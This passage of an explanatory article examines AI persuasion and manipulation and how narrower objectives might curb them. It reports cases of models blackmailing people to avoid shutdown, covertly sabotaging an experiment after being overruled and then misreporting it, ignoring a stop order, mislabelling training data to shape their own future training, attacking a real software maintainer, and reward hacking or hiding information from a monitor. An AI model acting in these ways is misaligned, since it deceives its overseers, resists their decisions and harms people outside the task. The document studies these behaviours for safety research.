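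The study therefore shows that some models will threaten a person when they have few other ways to avoid shutdown, but we can infer little about ordinary use from how often they do so. AISI criticised many tests of this kind in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Blackmail is also closer to coercion than to persuasion.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against misbehaviour in these blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 and found several in which agents influenced people by other means. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it told the team that the experiment had completed successfully and admitted the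 truth only after the project lead asked specific questions.

In the same scenario, ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, and an eleventh did so once in 20, though many of them interfered openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that suspecting a test led it to do so.

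In another scenario, an agent was helping the founder of a failing company close it down. The founder had moved $35,000 to his own account and was misleading his investors about how much money was left. In one run, GPT-5.5 first sent the investors the misleading figure. After finding stronger evidence of fraud, it reported its findings to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the figure.

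By sending the warning, the agent tried, unasked, to change what people believed and did. The warning appears to have been truthful within the story, so it doesn't count as manipulation. It also worked against the task the founder had set, so an agent may try to persuade people because of values it picked up in training, even when doing so doesn't serve its objective. Lynch and colleagues still consider it a failure, because the agent took an irreversible step using private information and could have been wrong about the founder. They think it should have refused to help any further.

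The researchers caution that they were searching for failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models. A model with a low rate in one scenario might have a high rate in a version tailored to that model.

### Willingness on request

Models are far more likely to try to persuade when someone asks them to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval. They told ten models to persuade a simulated person of a statement, as if the model's life depended on it. The 600 statements fell into six categories, from harmless facts to calls for serious violence. GPT-4o played the listener, who always started out doubtful, and also judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it worked.

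Every model tried to persuade the listener of the harmless statements every time. Only Anthropic's Claude models refused to argue for some controversial political positions or for weakening human control over AI. On the most harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the listener in about 30% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in most. Additional training meant to remove GPT-4o's safeguards cut its refusals on these topics from 10–40% to 0–3%.

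The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of sampled replies. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The usual correction for this is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This is good enough to trust large differences between models, though not small ones.

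Kowal and colleagues say they measure propensity, but their models had instructions to persuade, so the result is closer to obedience in the sense used here. Propensity and obedience can differ. Claude models were the most reluctant to argue for harmful positions on request, yet a later Anthropic model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's report. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since that model ran without its usual filters and Kowal and colleagues tested much older models. Still, a request to argue for violence is easy to recognise as harmful, while an agent working on a technical task has to notice for itself that it has started manipulating somebody.

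### How often it happens

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an action outside the task, as did 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs. These figures cover all 19 such actions, but the most serious attempts to influence people were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting that effort as 1 run in 43 gives a rate of about 2%, with a plausible range from under 0.1% to 12%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

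Replaying part of the incident gives a much higher figure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the agent from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If only 1 run in 43 gets there, Mythos 5 would begin the attack from that point in about 2% of all runs.

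AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and its test conditions were unusual. Ordinary products that use the same models have filters, and their users mostly set tasks the models can solve. But AISI noticed the behaviour only because its security team spotted unusual network traffic, which a misleading message to one maintainer would not normally produce. Kumari says other AI models have also carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in AISI's simulated tests.

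In most of the cases involving technical tasks, the people who set up the system also pushed it toward persuasion. GPT-4's testers directed it to a hiring site, MJ Rathbun's operator gave it a combative personality, and the designers of the blackmail scenario removed the alternatives. AISI's push was weaker and partly accidental. Cases without any push may be rare because models seldom turn to manipulation when an honest route is available, or because researchers find such cases only by accident, as AISI did.

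### Imitation or goal pursuit

AISI attributes the incident to persistent goal pursuit. The task was difficult, the agent kept looking for solutions, and some that it found involved deceiving people. But a language model might do the same things because its training data describes people doing them. Many accounts of hacking describe tricking a person to get past a security system, so a model that continues a story about hacking may well include such a trick. This explanation is even more plausible for the blackmail scenario, because most readers would expect blackmail in a story that mentions both a secret affair and a planned shutdown.

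Mythos 5's persistence is some evidence that it was pursuing a goal. When Kowal and colleagues let GPT-4o and a small Llama model continue for ten turns, the models tried to persuade less often as the conversations drifted to other subjects or the models began to flatter the listener. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept trying to persuade the maintainer and changed its approach when someone challenged it. But a good imitation of a determined hacker would also change its approach, so a single transcript can't show whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

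The difference between models is also hard to explain by imitation alone. Mythos 5 and the three models that Anthropic compared it with were probably all trained on a great deal of text about hackers, yet Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and the others in at most 13%. The gap must come from their later training or their abilities. Mythos 5 may have a stronger tendency to pursue goals, or it may tend to play a different character. If the other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, they may also have been more likely to depart from what came before.

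An imitation that adapted to circumstances well enough would count as goal-directed under Kenton and colleagues' definition, and which explanation was right would matter little to the maintainer. The explanations lead to different predictions when the familiar story and the goal call for different actions. A system that pursues a goal should try persuasion even in unfamiliar situations where it has no story to imitate. It should also stop trying to influence someone once this no longer helps, which is the test proposed earlier for MJ Rathbun.

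Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment of this type, although the influence was on a training process rather than a person. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, that other model had refused a request for ethical reasons, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

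Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts when the correct label would discourage well-meant refusals, but in only 3.3% when the wrong label would discourage them. A fixed habit of treating these refusals as compliant would have produced about the same rate in both versions, so the model was choosing its label at least partly for its expected effect. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% in the first version to 16.7% in the second, so habit or a loose reading of the instructions may explain some of its errors. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the first version, but the transcripts all showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that Claude models tend to care about.

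In October 2026, AISI (2026) published a similar investigation into how alignment failures had contributed to the Mythos 5 incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, the model agreed that attacking would be harmful, but attacked anyway.

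The model's reasoning often contained the false conclusion that its targets were simulated, and never the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on. A more innocent explanation is that an agent working on a simulated network has some reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated too. AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people in the original incident, according to the technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. But the innocent explanation fits the replays less well, since the edited summary given to the model included the fact that the person was real.

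These replays are good evidence that the model gave little weight to the maintainer's interests. They are weaker evidence about imitation, because the edits changed whether the attack was acceptable but not whether it would be useful. A system trying to solve the challenge would ignore such an edit, and so would one imitating a ruthless hacker. A better test would be to tell the agent that the maintainer's approval could no longer help it solve the challenge.

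Replays would also reduce the number of runs such a test needs. Suppose an agent manipulates a maintainer in 2% of full runs when the approval is useful and in 0.2% when it isn't. Researchers would need over 500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they instead replayed from a point where the agent attacks 83% of the time, and the edit lowered this to 40%, about 20 replays of each version would be enough. However, this would test only the agent's last step. To learn why it turned to a person, researchers would have to start earlier in the transcript, where the behaviour is rarer, so they would need more runs.

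## Can an objective be narrowed so that it leaves people alone?

The agent in AISI's test had a purely technical task and still pressured a maintainer, so picking an objective that doesn't mention people isn't enough. Researchers have proposed deliberately narrowing an objective's scope by changing which gains count towards the score, when the system is scored, how far ahead it looks, or what it knows.

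### Counting only some of the gains

The click-counting recommender described earlier could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring it on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the user, with the opinions they had at the start, would click on each post. The recommender can still raise its score by finding posts the user likes, but not by changing what the user likes.

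Suppose a user clicks on 60% of ordinary posts and 50% of angry ones, but reading one angry post raises the chance that they click on the next angry one to 80%. Over two posts, angry ones get 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks on average and ordinary ones get 1.2, so a recommender scored on real clicks shows angry posts. If the score instead counts the clicks predicted for the user as they were before reading any posts, two angry posts get only 1.0, so the recommender shows ordinary ones.

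This works only if the click model describes the original user. If half of its data on angry posts came from people who had already read one, it would predict a click rate of 65%, and the recommender would choose angry posts after all. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to write down which beliefs a system should promote. The agent's score for an action $a$ is then

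$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

where $Z$ is the delicate part and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the state it would have been in if the agent had taken some default action $\bar{a}$. Everything else responds to $a$ as usual.

In the reviewer example, let $Z$ be the reviewer's mood and let the default be to send no message. A friendly message raised the chance that she accepts the unimproved patch from 0.55 to 0.80. A path-specific objective still scores the message at 0.55, because it uses the neutral mood she would have been in without the message. It scores improving the code at 0.65, so the agent works on the code even if the message could never backfire.

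The drawback depends on what the developers include in $Z$. If $Z$ covers everything the reviewer believes about the patch, a clear and truthful explanation of the code adds nothing to the score either. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The score is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure what the reviewer would otherwise have thought, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

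A path-specific agent can still benefit from a change that it didn't aim for. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent values each plan as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, even through a random error by the agent, it takes the short path. Similarly, a coding agent that accidentally flattered a reviewer could still take advantage of her good mood.

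Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests. They were about as accurate as ordinary training and took less than 15% longer to train. None stopped the drift entirely, because even random recommendations caused some drift in this simulation.

A system may influence people even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing the incentive is enough if the delicate part of the environment is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But the posts that interest a user most might also radicalise them, in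 which case a recommender that only tried to interest its users would do harm. Language models raise a similar problem if they write persuasively by default.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing from this influence. Most of the time, its operators shut it down with a score of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. The reward is

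$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the true outcome, and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If investors read a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6 and investors read it. If the oracle predicts 10.5 instead, the company earns 10.5, because investors' response to the forecast makes it come true.

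Suppose that an answer scores 100 minus the squared error, and that erasures occur 1% of the time. The expected scores are:

| When the oracle is scored | It predicts 6 | It predicts 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always, after investors read the answer | 96.76 | 100 |
| Only in the 1% of cases when nobody reads it | 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 | 0.01 × 79.75 ≈ 0.80 |

An ordinary oracle scores higher with the self-fulfilling answer. A counterfactual oracle scores zero in the 99% of cases when investors read its answer, even if the answer persuades them to give the oracle more power. In the 1% of cases that count, nobody has read the persuasive answer, so it is just a bad forecast. A different erasure rate would change both scores in the second row by the same factor, so the honest answer would still score higher.

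After the oracle trained on 26 such companies, its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for answers that people read. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its predictions. Such predictions are useless to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast comes out, but they work well as warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true.

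The design has other drawbacks. An automatic system has to be able to check the outcome, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also mustn't ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate that people would read the second one's answer. And since the oracle learns only from erasures, an erasure rate of 1% means it would take about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

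According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this type of solution should work for incentive problems in many other settings. But it fits the coding agent poorly. If nobody reads a patch, no reviewer can accept it, so the developers would need an automatic check of its quality. If they had a check they trusted, they could have scored the agent on that from the start.

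Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting what an oracle can say. An oracle that can answer only yes or no has little room to argue. But if an oracle's score depends on what happens after people read its answer, even a short answer may be chosen because it makes itself true. For instance, the oracle may name a share as one that will rise, and the price then rises because people rush to buy it. Combining short answers can be risky too. If the longest answer that seems safe is 5 bits (32 possible messages), two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer can exceed that limit, because together they can send any of 1,024 messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and scoring the first half before asking for the second.

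### Looking only one step ahead

A long horizon can give an agent a reason to build up a reviewer's goodwill. Suppose writing a flattering message takes time away from the code and lowers the chance of acceptance today by 0.05, but raises it by 0.03 for each of the next ten patches. An agent trained on the total number of accepted patches gains 0.25 on average by sending the message. A *myopic* agent, trained only on today's result, would lose 0.05 by sending it, so it doesn't. But it also has no reason to do useful things that pay off later, such as writing documentation.

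Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of planning by having an overseer look ahead for the agent. At each step, the agent receives

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the later rewards that the agent actually collects. Under MONA, the agent learns a long-term plan only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

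They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same supervision for both:

- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA it scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.
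- The model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries. It was supposed to leave out one detail about the applicant. Ordinary training taught it to hide that detail in the wording of the summary, where a monitor didn't notice it. MONA did not.
- In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw this happen. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The myopic agent didn't.

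The researchers built these settings to make the problem appear, and the language model tasks had only two steps. None of them tested persuasion.

MONA gives an agent no reason to win over a reviewer today to help next month's patches, but it gives the agent a reason to influence whoever approves the current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove this using the same definition of a control incentive as before. They acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, because a model can do that in a single reply.

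The overseer can't avoid this risk by waiting to see the results before approving a step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model completed the loan task from the agent's summary, the agent went back to hiding the forbidden detail. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, and a persuasive agent could influence that judgment.

MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

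A myopic training objective also does not guarantee a myopic agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some learners learned to act for later rewards even though the researchers had set them to count only the current one. A language model may also have longer-term goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue plans that MONA, their myopic training method, never rewarded.

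### Leaving people out of what the system knows

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on advanced AI that doesn't model people. Leaving out such models would mainly limit a system's capability. The system might still have something to gain by persuading people, but it would lack the knowledge to do it well. They argue that a small design error is enough to make a system with a good model of people manipulative.

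Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system's work is easier to check if the system is ignorant about people. Suppose an AI designs transit systems, half of its designs are good, and experts approve 90% of the good ones. If the experts also approve 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the approved designs are good. A system that models the experts might learn to make bad designs look good. If the experts approved 80% of the bad designs, only about 53% of the approved designs would be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. Keeping the system ignorant about people wouldn't remove the problem completely, because developers who keep revising a system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them, though more weakly.

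*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expects such a system to be much worse at tricking people. But he thinks a sufficiently advanced one would probably still have instrumental goals that conflict with what people want. It might also create other models that reason about the world outside its field.

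One objection is that today's language models already know a great deal about people. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that training on human text and video makes this likely, and suggested training on computer-generated virtual worlds instead. Their proposal therefore supports building a different kind of system, but does little to make an existing chatbot safer. Even a system trained in virtual worlds might learn about people indirectly, for example about travellers from a transit problem or about a puzzle's author from the puzzle.

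But a system can use information about people without having an incentive to influence them. If a recommender is scored on the clicks predicted for the user as they were before it influenced them, it needs information about what that user likes, but changing those preferences doesn't raise its score. Developers of language models could in principle change what training rewards without removing what the models have learned about people.

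### Useful work needs somebody's approval

Somebody usually has to accept work before it becomes useful, and if the system's score depends on that decision, the system can again raise its score by influencing a person. Developers can sometimes replace the person with an automatic check, such as scoring a coding agent only on whether its code passes the tests. Kumar and Garrabrant want people to translate more tasks into specifications that can be checked this way. They admit that it isn't clear how to do this for complex tasks, where what people want is hard to write down.

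Developers could instead keep the reviewer but not use her decisions in training, so that training wouldn't reward the agent for winning her over. But if an operator later tells the agent to get a patch accepted, it has a new reason to win her over. A myopic or path-specific objective used only during training has the same limitation.

A person can also become relevant without being part of the score, as the maintainer did in AISI's test. Scoring the hacking challenge differently might not have prevented this. Cutting off the agent's internet access would have, but it would also have stopped the agent from downloading the tools AISI wanted to allow. So even a carefully designed score may need to be combined with limits on what the agent can do.

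Another objection is that narrow systems will lose to general ones. In the example with angry posts, the redesigned recommender gets about 8% fewer real clicks than its rival (1.2 versus 1.3). A company that makes money from clicks would have to accept that loss or hope its competitors accept it too.

STEM AI would give up far more, since it couldn't do most of the work that people use language models for. Hubinger replies that solving purely scientific problems, such as protein folding, could still bring enormous economic benefits, perhaps enough to fund safety work on more general systems. But he points out that STEM AI couldn't do that safety work itself, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. STEM AI might also make dangerous AI easier to build. The leading developers have so far chosen to build general models.

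### Rules and thresholds for general models

Developers train general models to follow rules about how they influence people, rather than trying to remove every reason to do so. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, allows evidence and sound arguments but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, forbids models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda. Under such rules, a coding agent can explain the merits of its patch, whereas a strict path-specific objective would give it no reason to.

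The rules work only as well as the training, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed in how it behaved towards the maintainer. Explicit instructions can also fail. El and Zou's models became more deceptive even though they were told to stay truthful.

Some developers also set thresholds, levels of ability that require extra precautions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. The company told Axios it had developed new tests, some with human participants.

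In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described its critical level for manipulation as "exploratory". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps that level and adds lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant risks before a model becomes critically dangerous. The tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. So a model could be quite manipulative and require no extra measures under the framework, as long as it stayed below the critical level.

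The framework treats manipulation as misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm. For misuse risks, the company considers what other publicly available models can do. If rival models are equally manipulative and have few safeguards, it may judge that releasing one more adds little risk. Every developer could reason this way, even if the models together did a lot of harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

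OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework. It said persuasion risks didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would address them through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's limits on campaigning are aimed at people who use a model to influence others, not at an agent that starts manipulating people unasked. Preventing that depends mostly on the rules developers train into their models and the access operators give those models.
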